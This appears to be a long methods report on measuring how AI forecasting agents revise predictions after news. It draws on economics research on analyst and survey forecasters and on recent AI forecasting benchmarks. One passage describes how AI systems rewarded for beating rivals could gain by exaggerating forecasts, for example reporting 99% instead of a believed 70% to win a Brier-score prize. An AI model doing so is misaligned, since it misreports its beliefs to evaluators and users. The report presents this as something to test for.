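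On average, the analysts overreacted slightly. When Chen and colleagues regressed forecast errors on revisions, the coefficient was −0.096, which corresponds to a responsiveness of about 1.11. They sorted the forecasts by surprise and found overreaction in every group, but it was stronger after bad surprises and weaker after large ones. Revisions were about 18% larger after bad surprises than after good surprises of the same size. Beyond a certain point, bigger surprises led to smaller revisions.

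Smaller revisions after bigger surprises can be rational if analysts don't know how reliable the guidance is. Careful guidance is rarely far off, so a figure a long way from the analyst's own estimate is probably careless. Suppose an analyst's forecasts have a typical error (standard deviation) of 10 cents. The analyst thinks the guidance is equally likely to be careful, with a typical error of 5 cents, or careless, with a typical error of 30 cents. If all the errors follow normal distributions, Bayes' rule gives these revisions:

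| Surprise | Probability that the guidance is careful | Ideal revision |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 72% | 3.0 cents |
| 10 cents | 67% | 5.7 cents |
| 20 cents | 41% | 7.8 cents |
| 30 cents | 11% | 5.3 cents |

Suppose three analysts have surprises of 10, 20 and 30 cents and all make the ideal revision. The third revises by 5.3 cents against a peer baseline of 6.7 cents, and so appears to underreact by about a fifth. Dividing each revision by the analyst's surprise makes the comparison worse, because the three analysts move 57%, 39% and 18% of the way to the guidance.

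A Bayesian who doubted the guidance's reliability would still respond equally to good and bad surprises of the same size, so doubt alone doesn't explain why bad news had more effect. Chen and colleagues suggest that analysts dislike not knowing how reliable the guidance is and guard against the worse possibility. Analysts tend to benefit when the companies they cover do well, so for them the worse possibility is that bad news is reliable or that good news is unreliable. Consistent with this, their forecasts were about right on average before the guidance and slightly too low afterwards.

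The researchers also looked at the 5% of firms with the most accurate guidance, where analysts should have had few doubts. For these firms, revisions were nearly proportional to surprises, and the difference between good and bad news almost disappeared. An evaluator of AI systems could therefore choose news from sources with a known record of accuracy, or tell every system the source's record.

However, some of the analysts' revisions may reflect other news, because their initial forecasts came out an average of 43 days before the guidance and their revised ones about four days after it.

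### News printed on the survey form

The form for the Survey of Professional Forecasters shows the latest official figures next to the spaces for new forecasts, so respondents can hardly miss them. They also predicted those same figures in the previous round. Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, used the differences to measure how much the new figures surprised each person. They did this for 14 economic variables, with data from as early as 1968 up to 2016, and then divided each revision into parts:

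revision = constant + response to public news + move away from the old forecast + residual

The residual is the part of the revision that the printed figures and the old forecast don't explain. Adam and colleagues attribute it mainly to private information, although it could also include a response to public news that wasn't on the form.

The paper then tested which parts predicted forecast errors. For every variable and horizon, forecasters stayed too close to their old forecasts. They overreacted to the residual in nearly all cases. They usually underreacted to the public figures but overreacted to them for some variables.

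The researchers show that a single mistake, overconfidence in private information, can produce all three patterns. Suppose a forecaster has an old forecast, a public figure and her own reading of the economy, all equally reliable and with independent errors. Each deserves a third of the weight. If she thinks the typical error in her own reading is half its true size, she treats the reading as four times as precise as the others, because precision depends on the square of the error. She therefore gives it two thirds of the weight. Her new forecast is only twice as precise as each of its ingredients, but she believes it is six times as precise. When another public figure and another reading arrive in the next round, she gives them the wrong weights:

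| | Old forecast | Public figure | Own reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal weight | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Her weight | 55% | 9% | 36% |

Adam and colleagues estimate that professional forecasters underestimate the typical error in their private information by a factor of two to five.

Another of their results supports comparing forecasters with their peers. They averaged everyone's residuals for the same quarter and recalculated each forecast with that average in place of the person's own residual. Squared errors fell for almost every variable and horizon. Errors rose when they instead kept only the part of the residual specific to each person. The movement that forecasters shared therefore contained information, and individual departures from it were mostly noise.

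An evaluator could repeat this analysis with AI systems by giving them all the same release. The evaluator would have to collect each system's forecast of the figure beforehand to measure how far the released figure differed from it.

### Using other analysts to measure the news

When nobody can measure the public news directly, the movement of the whole group can stand in for it. Taipliadis (2025), in *Heterogeneous Responses to Signals and the Predictability of Forecast Errors*, does this with analysts' forecasts of company revenue. Suppose an analyst raises a forecast from $100 million to $108 million while the consensus rises from $102 million to $105 million. The revision of $8 million has three parts:

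- $3 million matches the rise in the consensus, which represents public news.
- $2 million closes the analyst's earlier gap with the consensus.
- $3 million takes the analyst above the new consensus, which suggests private information.

The actual method also estimates how strongly each analyst usually responds to public news, and it uses a statistical filter to remove the group's shared moods.

In forecasts made one quarter ahead, each 1% that an analyst added because of private information was associated with an error of about 0.73% in the opposite direction. Analysts responded close to ideally to public news at that horizon, but underreacted slightly to it in forecasts made three quarters ahead.

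Taipliadis then used past errors to correct later forecasts from 2005 to mid-2023. Corrections that used only the size of the whole revision generally made the forecasts worse. Treating the three parts separately reduced squared errors by 14.9% one quarter ahead, 7.1% three quarters ahead and 4.1% six quarters ahead.

An analyst's distance from peers can therefore help predict errors, but it doesn't prove that the analyst overreacted. The correction mostly moves outlying forecasts towards the consensus, which would also improve them if their errors were just noise. Unlike a leave-one-out mean, the consensus also includes the analyst's own forecast. That forecast can have a large effect on the consensus because fewer than four analysts, on average, forecast the same firm's revenue for the same quarter.

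### Two answers about the same consensus

Respondents to the Survey of Professional Forecasters can see the previous round's average forecast before they submit their next forecasts. Two pairs of economists studied how respondents react to that average and reached opposite conclusions.

Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, regressed forecast errors on public information that forecasters already had. If forecasters use such information well, it shouldn't predict their errors. For inflation forecasts between 1970 and 2020, the coefficient on the previous consensus was −0.19. Inflation tended to be lower than forecast when the previous consensus had been high, so forecasters had overreacted to the consensus. They also overreacted to recent inflation, but underreacted to unemployment and changes in the exchange rate.

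Broer and Kohlhas explain this mixture by arguing that forecasters think their own information is better than other people's. Suppose the consensus rises by 0.2 points. If the other forecasters respond to half of any news they receive, the news justified a rise of 0.4 points. Someone who thinks they respond to only a fifth of it will conclude that the news justified a rise of a full point, and will overreact. But someone with a low opinion of the others may also dismiss the consensus as unreliable, so the overall effect can be overreaction or underreaction. Forecasters in the survey do seem overconfident. The ranges that should have contained actual inflation 95% of the time did so only 72% to 85% of the time, depending on how the researchers calculated them.

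An AI agent that reads prediction-market prices could make the same mistake if it misjudges how much other traders know.

Gemmi and Valchev find that forecasters underreact to the previous consensus in all fifteen series they studied. They measure the news in the consensus as the gap between it and the forecaster's own previous forecast, because only the part that surprises the forecaster should cause a revision. In their regression, which also includes the forecaster's revision, the coefficient on this gap was 0.68 for consumer prices three quarters ahead.

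However, a positive coefficient in this regression means only that forecasters give public information too little weight relative to their private information. Suppose a forecaster should give private evidence and the consensus a weight of 20% each, but gives them 40% and 30%. The forecaster overreacts to both, but the coefficient is still positive because the weight on private evidence is twice what it should be and the weight on the consensus is only one and a half times what it should be.

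The two results therefore contradict each other less than they seem to, and an evaluator who controls what AI systems read doesn't need either regression.

### Forecasts written to stand out

If professional forecasters exaggerate what sets them apart, as Gemmi and Valchev argue, their published forecasts don't reflect what they believe. Broer and Kohlhas describe why forecasters would exaggerate in a contest that only the best forecast wins. Moving slightly away from your best estimate barely changes your chance of being right, but fewer rivals will have made the same forecast.

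In Gemmi and Valchev's model, a forecaster tries to minimise the expected value of:

(forecast − outcome)² − λ × (forecast − average forecast)²

When λ is zero, only accuracy matters. When it is between 0 and 1, the forecaster also gains from being far from the average. If g is the weight that private evidence deserves and p the weight that public evidence deserves, the published forecast uses these weights instead:

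weight on private evidence = g / (1 − λ + λg)

weight on public evidence = (1 − λ)p / (1 − λ + λg)

Suppose the correct weight is 40% for both public and private evidence, and λ is 0.5. Published forecasts then give private evidence a weight of 57% and public evidence 29%. Two forecasters both expected growth of 2%, and a new public figure points to 3%. One also has private evidence for 4%, while the other's private evidence still points to 2%. Their honest revisions would be +1.2 and +0.4 percentage points, but they publish revisions of +1.43 and +0.29. The first forecaster seems five times as responsive as the second, although the first's beliefs changed only three times as much.

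Gemmi and Valchev argue that the incentive to stand out affects respondents even though the survey doesn't publish their names, because they find it convenient to submit the same forecasts that they publish elsewhere under their own names. Gemmi and Valchev estimate that forecasters' true beliefs differ by 20% to 80% less than the survey suggests. Exaggeration makes the consensus more accurate, because it gives more weight to private evidence, whose errors largely cancel out in the average.

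Their main evidence is the Federal Reserve's confidential internal forecasts, which mostly lack these biases. Forecasts of government spending are an exception, and the staff also appear to underreact to the previous consensus on consumer prices. The comparison is not very precise, because the Federal Reserve provides only one series of forecasts per variable. For inflation in the GDP price index, the coefficient on public information is 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 1.1, which includes both zero and the professional forecasters' 0.81. The staff may also simply be better at using public information.

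Overconfidence would produce many of the same patterns, and Adam and colleagues do not settle whether people rely too much on private information because they misjudge it or because they want to stand out. An evaluator needs to know which, to decide whether to correct the forecaster's beliefs or change its incentives.

AI systems could develop this habit if people reward or select them for beating rivals. Suppose twenty-one systems all estimate that an event has a 70% chance, and the one with the best Brier score on that question wins a prize. If all of them report 70%, each has about a 5% chance of winning. If one reports 99% instead, it will win outright 70% of the time, although its expected Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.29. When the prize depends on many questions, one lucky answer counts for less, so the incentive to exaggerate is weaker.

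Systems shouldn't have an incentive to exaggerate their revisions when each one's reward depends only on its own expected accuracy. Subtracting the other forecasters' average score, as Metaculus does in its Peer score, doesn't change which forecast is best to submit, because a system can't affect its rivals' scores. The incentive returns if only the system with the highest total gets a prize. The four agents that estimated inflation in April 2026 were asked only for predictions, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate. To check for this exaggeration, an evaluator could give a system the same news twice, once with instructions to be accurate and once with instructions to win a contest, and compare the revisions.

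### Forecasters who do not revise

Some forecasters don't respond to public news until they have a strong enough reason. *Lumpy Forecasts* (Baley and Turén, 2024) finds that professionals change their inflation forecasts infrequently but by large amounts. Its model explains this partly by a fixed penalty for each revision, which makes small changes not worthwhile.

A peer comparison can be misleading when a forecaster postpones small revisions. Suppose three news items each justify raising an inflation forecast by 0.1 points. A forecaster who revises only when the change would be at least 0.25 points does nothing after the first two items and then adds 0.3 after the third. Compared with peers who revise by 0.1 each time, this forecaster seems to ignore the news twice and then overreact by a factor of three, even though its total revision is correct.

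Natural disasters are useful for studying who revises their forecasts, because they are public and usually come without warning. Baker, McElroy and Sheng (2020), in *Expectation Formation Following Large, Unexpected Shocks*, matched individual economic forecasts with large disasters in 54 countries. Some forecasters consistently revised more often than others, but forecasters in general took in new information faster after a disaster. Those who normally paid close attention tended to move away from the previous consensus, and the normally inattentive tended to move towards it.

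The difference probably arises because people who rarely update have older news to catch up on. Their revisions after an earthquake may reflect months of economic data as well as the earthquake, so they are a poor comparison for someone who revised the week before. AI systems can differ in the same way if one runs every hour and another runs only when a user asks. An evaluator can prevent this by getting a fresh forecast from both just before the news arrives.

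## Unequal evidence, starting points, timing and noise

A system can revise its forecast correctly and still differ from its peers because it read different documents, started from a different forecast, last updated on a different day, or simply by chance. Economists who study records of human forecasts have to work around these problems, but an evaluator who runs AI systems can prevent most of them.

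### Agents that read different things

Suppose two independent articles appear about a bill in parliament. The first is three times as likely to appear if the bill will pass as if it will fail, and the second is twice as likely. An agent that reads both should raise its log-odds by ln 3 + ln 2, or 1.79. An agent that finds only the first should raise them by 1.10. The second agent will then seem to underreact by 39% compared with the first, although it gave the right weight to everything it read.

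AI agents differ widely in how much they read. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) gave agents built on eight models the same prompt, the same sources and up to 100 tool calls for each of 287 questions. The agents that read more pages gained more accuracy from their research (a rank correlation of 0.83). Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash read the most and gained the most. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate model without research, but it opened less than one page per question and gained only 2.4 points on the Brier Index from research. If Opus revised its forecast less than Kimi did after a news report, it might have discounted the news or never opened the article.

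### Less information or worse judgement

Economists have a way to separate these two explanations in human forecasts. Benhima and Bolliger (2025), in *Do Local Forecasters Have Better Information?*, studied monthly forecasts of inflation and growth for 51 countries from 1998 to 2021. They counted a forecasting institution as foreign if it had no headquarters or subsidiary in the country. Foreign forecasters updated about 10% less often than local ones, and their errors were 9% larger for inflation and 6% larger for growth. The study adjusts for the institution, the country and the date, so these figures mostly come from institutions that forecast both for countries where they have offices and for countries where they don't.

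Benhima and Bolliger regressed each institution's errors on its revisions to check whether foreign forecasters responded worse to news. The average coefficient for inflation was 0.01 for local forecasters and 0.01 lower for foreign ones, with a standard error of 0.02. The two groups also expected inflation and growth to be about equally persistent. Foreign forecasters therefore didn't seem to over- or underreact more than local ones.

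The next test was whether foreign forecasters had less precise information than local ones. Forecasters with less information of their own rely more on public figures, so a misleading figure should affect them more. Suppose a preliminary figure overstates inflation by one point. If foreign forecasters give it a weight of 50% and local forecasters give it 30%, their forecasts will be 0.5 and 0.3 points too high, so the local average will be 0.2 points below the foreign one. Benhima and Bolliger found this pattern. After they adjusted for the outcome and earlier forecasts, each extra point of average upward revision lowered the local inflation forecast by 0.08 points relative to the foreign one.

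A third test subtracts the group's average error and average revision from each member's own, which cancels the outcome. If the two groups are equally biased, a more negative relationship between the resulting errors and revisions indicates noisier information. For inflation, the coefficient was −0.26 for local forecasters and about −0.30 for foreign ones.

A simpler comparison, regressing each group's average error on its average revision, would have missed the difference. A better-informed group can have a larger coefficient in this regression, although many economists interpret a larger coefficient as a sign of poorer information. If foreign forecasters saw only public figures and used them rationally, they would all make the same forecast and their coefficient would be zero. Local forecasters who also had private clues would have a positive coefficient, because their average forecast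 would underreact to the combined clues.

An evaluator could apply the same reasoning to one AI model using two different search tools. If the model's errors are larger with the weaker tool but unrelated to its revisions with either tool, it probably needs better evidence rather than better judgement. However, this comparison requires many resolved questions, and giving the systems equal evidence is easier.

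### Frozen documents

Several teams have built archives of old news for testing forecasting agents. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) uses 7.36 million news articles and replays the first three months of 2026 one day at a time. An agent can search only the articles published by the simulated date. *Hindcast* (2026) takes a similar approach with about 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments.

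A frozen archive gives agents the same material to search, but they still choose what to look for. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that even two runs of one agent on the same date can follow different research paths. The search engine can add to the variation. *Forecast-Dojo*'s archive always returns the same results for the same query, but the paper points out that another benchmark, BTF-2, ranks documents with a live Google search, so its results can change between runs.

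To make the reading equal as well, the evaluator has to put the same documents in every prompt, which makes the test less realistic. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) makes this objection to small frozen collections, which no longer resemble the live web that agents normally use. The evaluator can address this by testing the agents both ways. If an agent revises 40% less than its peers when it searches for itself, but about as much when everyone gets the same documents, the gap comes from its searches.

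Freezing the documents doesn't help if a model's training data included the news. Its starting forecast would already reflect the news, so it would be right not to revise. Wang and colleagues date all their questions to July 1, 2026, after the training data of the models they tested ended. As a check, they had the models forecast without any research. The best scored 55.0 on the Brier Index, not far above the 50 that a constant forecast of 50% scores, so the outcomes don't seem to have been in any model's training data.

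### Starting forecasts

Systems that read the same documents may still start from different forecasts. Measuring revisions in log-odds doesn't account for the probability each system had assigned to the news.

Suppose two systems are forecasting whether a company will go bankrupt this year. Both would forecast 60% if its bank refused to extend a loan and 30% if the bank agreed. System A assigns a 90% chance to the bank refusing, so it starts at 57%. System B assigns only a 20% chance, so it starts at 36%. The bank refuses, and both go to 60%. A's log-odds rise by 0.12 and B's by 0.98, so B's revision is about eight times as large as A's even though both updated correctly.

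If the evaluator knows a decision is coming, they can ask each system beforehand how likely each result is and what it would forecast after each one. B would say that it would forecast 60% after a refusal, so the evaluator would expect its later jump. For unexpected news, the evaluator can only compare systems with similar starting forecasts or give every system the same starting forecast.

Goel and colleagues gave five agents the same starting forecasts and let them update those forecasts as news arrived. The starting forecasts were the initial ones made by Qwen3.6 Plus, the weakest agent in their study. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro improved the forecasts by similar amounts, GLM 5.1 improved them less, and Qwen barely improved them. None of the five reached the score an agent would get for making no predictions, although some had beaten that score when they started from their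 own forecasts.

This makes the agents easier to compare, but it also changes the task. An agent that recognises a bad starting forecast should abandon it even if there is no news. When there is news, a peer comparison would count that correction as a response to it. The evaluator can limit this problem by choosing reasonable starting forecasts and by checking how far each system's forecast moves when it gets no news.

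Two systems with the same starting forecast should respond differently to new information if their forecasts rest on different amounts of evidence, so matching their starting forecasts isn't enough to make them comparable. *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments* (Balla-Elliott, 2025) uses "learning rate" to mean the share of the distance that a person moves towards a new figure, which other economists call the gain. Suppose two systems both expect inflation of 3%, and a new estimate of 4% has a typical error of one point. A system whose starting forecast also has a typical error of one point should have a learning rate of 0.5 and move to 3.5%. A system whose starting forecast has a typical error of half a point should have a learning rate of 0.2 and move only to 3.2%. An evaluator who supplies a starting forecast should therefore also supply the evidence behind it.

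A system's own earlier forecasts can also make its later ones less accurate. In *FutureSim*, GPT-5.5 answered 24.8% of questions correctly when it updated its forecasts as news arrived, and 31.2% when it forecast each question from scratch one day before the answer came out. Without any new articles, it got 17.9%. It therefore gained only about half as much from the news when updating as when starting from scratch. Attachment to earlier forecasts probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because starting from scratch also meant considering each question separately.

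### Old forecasts and approaching deadlines

Many forecasting questions ask whether something will happen by a certain date. If nothing happens, the probability should usually fall as the deadline approaches, so a system that hasn't updated for a while will have to lower its forecast by more at its next update than one that updated recently.

Suppose an event has the same chance of happening each day, and a 60% chance of happening within 60 days. After 30 days without it, the right forecast is 37%. News then doubles the odds, which raises the right forecast to 54%. One system last updated yesterday, to 38%, and another last updated a month ago, to 60%. Both now move to 54%. The first rose by 16 points and the second fell by 6, so they seem to disagree about whether the news made the event more likely.

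Some agents go much longer without updating their forecasts. When Goel and colleagues first ran DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agents made forecasts on the first day and then kept moving to the next day without changing them. The researchers had to add instructions that encouraged updating.

But old forecasts don't explain every difference. When Benhima and Bolliger counted only forecasts that differed from the institution's previous one, foreign forecasters' errors were still 8% larger for inflation and 6% larger for growth.

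*Forecast-Dojo* avoids unequal timing by having twelve models forecast 230 events on the same dates. When the models could do research, their average Brier score improved from 0.670 in the first third of an event's life to 0.606 in the last third. Without research, the score stayed about the same, so the improvement came from new evidence rather than the approaching deadline.

The dates aren't typical, though, because Ye and colleagues favour those when market prices moved a lot or there was a lot of news. This doesn't bias comparisons between the models, because their own revisions don't affect which dates are chosen. But the market will have overreacted in some of the large price changes, so comparing the models with the market on those dates would make the models seem too slow to update.

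### The same model, asked twice

*Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) reran forecasts of whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed. For every model, the forecast for a typical trial had a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points between runs. With that much variation, two runs will differ by 2.3 points on average even if there is no news. An evaluator who measures the size of a forecast's change but not its direction will mistake this noise for updating. Averaging ten runs before the news and ten after it reduces the average difference due to noise to 0.7 points.

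Some models vary much more. DeepSeek answered exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials, and for about a fifth of the trials it switched between the two across six runs. When forecasts are limited to between 1% and 99%, one such switch counts as a revision of 9.2 in log-odds, while evidence that is three times as likely if the event is going to happen as if it isn't justifies a revision of only 1.1.

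For a model like this, the order of the calculations affects the result. If four runs give 100% and two give 0%, the average probability is 67%. Converting each run to log-odds before averaging gives 82% if forecasts are limited to between 1% and 99%, and 91% if the limits are 0.1% and 99.9%. The evaluator should therefore average the probabilities before converting them.

Agents that run their own searches can vary even more because each run may find different information. On the Gulf of America question, Murphy found that the final forecasts of five runs had a standard deviation of 20 points.

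Forecasts that vary little between runs can still produce noisy revisions. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) ran a language model three times on each of 6,075 survey responses and found that about 96% of the variance in its forecasts came from differences between the responses, not between runs. If a set of forecasts is equally stable and has an overall standard deviation of 2 points, the noise in each forecast has a standard deviation of only 0.4 points. But a revision contains the noise from two forecasts. If the true revisions have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, noise accounts for 56% of the variance in the measured revisions.

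Repeated runs reduce this noise, but they can't replace additional events. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the variance that comes from rerunning a model from the variance between questions. For an average over N events with K runs each, this gives:

variance of the average = (variance between events + variance between runs / K) / N

Suppose a system's gap from its peers has a standard deviation of 0.5 between events and 0.5 between runs on the same event. With 20 events, the standard error of the average gap is 0.16 with one run per event and 0.12 with ten. Even an unlimited number of runs would reduce it only to 0.11.

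### Running the same system with and without the news

An evaluator can measure a news story's effect on an AI system directly by starting a fresh copy that has never seen the story.

Balla-Elliott distinguishes three designs for experiments that give people information. A panel design compares each person's beliefs before and after. A design with a passive control group compares people who receive the information with others who receive none. With an active control group, everyone receives information, but some see a high figure and others a low one.

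With AI systems, the same model can be in both groups. Suppose a system forecasts 40% on Monday and 55% on Tuesday, after reading a story. Other copies get Tuesday's date and an unrelated article instead of the story, and their forecasts average 43%. The story's effect is the move from 43% to 55%, or 0.48 in log-odds, not the 0.61 measured from Monday's forecast. These copies are a passive control, and the unrelated article also controls for any change that comes merely from having more to read.

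An active control can remove the effect of unequal starting forecasts. Suppose two systems are forecasting this year's inflation, and each gives a new estimate half the weight. The evaluator shows some copies of each system the real estimate of 3.5% and other copies an altered estimate of 3.1%.

| System | Starting forecast | After an estimate of 3.1% | After an estimate of 3.5% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
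| A | 3.0% | 3.05% | 3.25% | 0.20 |
| B | 3.3% | 3.20% | 3.40% | 0.20 |

Raising the estimate by 0.4 points raises both systems' forecasts by 0.20 points, which correctly shows that they give it the same weight. If the evaluator used only the real estimate, A would move by 0.25 points and B by 0.10, and B would seem less than half as responsive. The altered figure has to be plausible and consistent with the rest of the documents. News such as a resignation has no figure to alter, so it needs a passive control.

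An evaluator can also randomise which documents each copy reads. For example, each run could include each of four articles with probability one half. An article's effect on the system is then the average forecast with it minus the average forecast without it. Comparing these effects across systems can show that one system responds strongly to a court ruling but ignores an opinion poll. A single before-and-after revision would not show this.

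The evaluator should also vary the order of the documents. Igoe and colleagues rearranged the same biology results and found that some models gave more weight to whatever came first. Among the models they had trained, the largest bias changed the odds by a factor of about 1.26. Reasoning before answering reduced the bias. If the evaluator always puts the background first and the news last, a system with this bias will seem to underreact to the news.

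### Agents that record their beliefs

Some agents record forecasts during their research, which provides many more revisions than their final answers do. Murphy's agent does this at every step. The agent in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* decides when to write a record, and the trained versions did so about four times per question. Each record contains the current probabilities, the facts and sources found so far, the search history and what to look for next. The agent then discards the original search results and continues from the record. Its Brier scores generally improved from the first record to the last.

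Such records would have helped with the April 2026 inflation forecasts, where nobody knew which agents had found the March gasoline prices. But two agents usually run different searches, so their revisions aren't directly comparable. The evaluator can solve this by giving the documents one agent found to the others in the same order. Murphy used a similar replay to compare an agent's own updates with those from formulas based on Bayes' rule.

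Keeping records also changes the forecasts. On market questions, it reduced the average standard deviation between runs from 9.4 to 3.0 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but slightly increased it for GPT-5.4. Evaluators should therefore compare record-keeping agents only with other record-keeping agents.

Agents that choose when to write a record typically do so after finding something useful, so their records include fewer of the searches that found nothing and should have left the forecast unchanged. Training can also affect revisions. The developers of the agent that writes about four records per question rewarded it for updates that reflected the evidence and penalized it for unsupported jumps, so its revisions may not be typical of other agents.

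### A complete test

An evaluator can combine these precautions in one procedure:

1. Choose the systems, and a rule for selecting events, before seeing any forecasts. Use events that happened after every model's training data ended, and count several questions about one event as a single event.
2. For each event, save a set of background documents from before the news and a separate set containing the news. Remove anything published later.
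3. Run each system ten times with the background documents and an unrelated article. The average is its starting forecast.
4. Run ten fresh copies with the same background documents and the news instead of the unrelated article. Use the same prompt and the same date as in step 3, and shuffle the documents in every run.
5. Average the probabilities in each condition, limit them to between 1% and 99%, and convert them to log-odds. The difference between the two conditions is the system's revision.
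6. Calculate the leave-one-out mean for each system and event. Fit a line through each system's revisions to estimate its relative responsiveness, and use the spread between runs to correct the slope for noise in the peer mean.
7. Repeat the calculation using only peers whose starting forecasts were close to the system's own. If the result changes a lot, different starting forecasts probably explain part of the original gap.
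8. When the news is a number, run more copies with an altered figure and compare how much weight each system gives it.
9. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with agents that search a frozen archive for themselves, first with the archive closed just before the news and then with the news included. Keep the date in the prompt the same, and record every page they open. If a gap appears only in this version, it comes from the agents' searches.

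With five systems, 100 events and ten runs per condition, steps 3 and 4 require 10,000 forecasts. If each forecast has noise with a standard deviation of 0.35 in log-odds, averaging the ten runs reduces the noise in a revision from about 0.5 to 0.16. An evaluator who can't run that many forecasts should usually cut runs before cutting events. The evaluator can still use the spread between the remaining runs to correct the slope, as long as each condition has at least two.

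## Errors that peers share and forecasts they copy

The most serious objection to peer baselines is that they may contain the same mistake as the revision the evaluator is judging. Giving every system the same documents makes their revisions easier to compare, but it also makes shared mistakes more likely, because an article that misleads one system may mislead the others in the same way.

### How a shared error disappears

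The earlier equation for a revision needs one more term, s, for an error that every forecaster makes after a particular event:

r = βλ + b + u + s

The peer mean also contains s, so subtracting it from the forecaster's revision removes the error completely and leaves the same gap as before.

Suppose the ideal revision is +0.40 and a misleading headline adds 0.60 to everyone's revision.

| Forecaster | Revision without the headline | Revision with it | Gap from peers, in both cases | Error with the headline |
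|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.50 | +1.10 | +0.15 | +0.70 |
| B | +0.40 | +1.00 | 0 | +0.60 |
| C | +0.30 | +0.90 | −0.15 | +0.50 |

With the headline, C revises more than twice as far as it should, yet it appears to underreact.

Fitting a line through many events doesn't solve the problem. Shared errors that vary from event to event move the system and its peers together, which pulls the slope towards 1:

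slope = (β β̄ var(λ) + var(s)) / (β̄² var(λ) + var(s))

In the earlier example, a system with a responsiveness of 0.7 had peers averaging 0.55, so the true slope was 1.27. Shared errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 would reduce the estimated slope to 1.15, even with no other noise. Running each system more often wouldn't help, because the shared error s is the same in every run.

### How often language models err together

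Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

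In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave probabilities for 568 resolved Metaculus questions without searching the web. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for members of a human crowd. All three models also leaned towards "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

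But 0.77 overstates how much the models' reasoning has in common, because each error is the forecast minus the same outcome. If two perfect forecasters give an event a 50% chance and it happens, both have an error of −0.5, although neither made a mistake. The Metaculus crowd's Brier score of 0.084 allows a rough correction. If the crowd's forecasts were the best possible, unforeseeable events account for 0.084 of the roughly 0.16 variance in each model's errors. Removing that part leaves a correlation of about 0.5. Some of this remaining correlation probably reflects recent news that the crowd had read and the models could not look up. Unforeseeable events don't affect a peer baseline, so the lower figure is more relevant.

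Newer models show the same tendency. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested Claude and Qwen models on Polymarket questions, also without web search. On questions that resolved on or after June 30, 2025, the squared errors of four Claude models had an average correlation of 0.75, compared with 0.53 between Claude and Qwen models. Unforeseeable outcomes also contribute to these correlations.

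The highest correlation comes from stock picking. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, collected daily calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks between February and November 2026. The models did not communicate, but when all three made a call on the same stock, they all recommended buying it more than 95% of the time, so their errors had a correlation of 0.96. However, a model that recommends buying the same stock every day never revises its recommendation, so this correlation is of little use for judging revisions.

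*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence of a mistake that all models share. The researchers paused simulated worlds, such as a game of FreeCiv, in which civilizations compete, and replayed each one 1,000 times with different random events to get the full range of possible outcomes. They asked 24 models for a number that the outcome should exceed no more than 25% of the time. At the longest horizon, outcomes exceeded it 56% of the time on average. In a similar test on historical US measles cases, outcomes exceeded the number 82% of the time at 20 weeks. All 28 models in the measles test chose numbers that were too low, so a peer set drawn from them would not have revealed the problem.

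### The effective number of peers

Correlated errors also reduce the benefit of having many peers. If n forecasters' errors each have a variance of σ² and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the error in their average has this variance:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

For m independent forecasters it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of peers:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ, so adding more peers cannot raise m above that limit.

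Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured error correlations for four small models from different developers. Each question offered one true and one false answer. Errors had an average correlation of 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between runs of different models.

| Peer set | Number | Correlation | Effective number | Ceiling |
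|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three models in Spiro's study | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Runs of one small model | 10 | 0.68 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Ten models from different developers | 10 | 0.40 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| People in a crowd | 10 | 0.20 | 3.6 | 5.0 |

Spiro gives 1.3 as the effective number for three models, but the formula gives 1.2. The 1.3 figure is the upper limit, however many such models are used.

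Begin and colleagues also tested the ceiling directly by having copies of one model trade in a simulated prediction market. The effective number was between 1.4 and 1.5 whether there were 5 copies or 40, and the market was no more accurate than a single copy.

Correlated errors make a peer baseline a worse guide to the ideal revision, but they also make the systems agree more closely, so the comparison looks more precise. Suppose a system and its ten peers all have errors in their revisions with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the errors are independent, the error in the peer mean has a standard deviation of 0.16. At a correlation of 0.68, this rises to 0.42, but the standard deviation of the noise in the gap between the system and the peer mean falls from 0.52 to 0.30, because most of the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

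### Errors in forecasts and errors in revisions

All these correlations describe errors in forecasts or answers at one moment, but a peer baseline depends on errors in revisions, which can be very different.

Suppose an event has a 1.5% chance of happening, but every system forecasts 5%. Evidence then arrives that is three times as likely if the event will happen than if it won't. The right forecast rises to 4.4%, and the systems' forecasts rise to 14%. The systems still share a large error, but each has made the ideal revision of 1.10 in log-odds.

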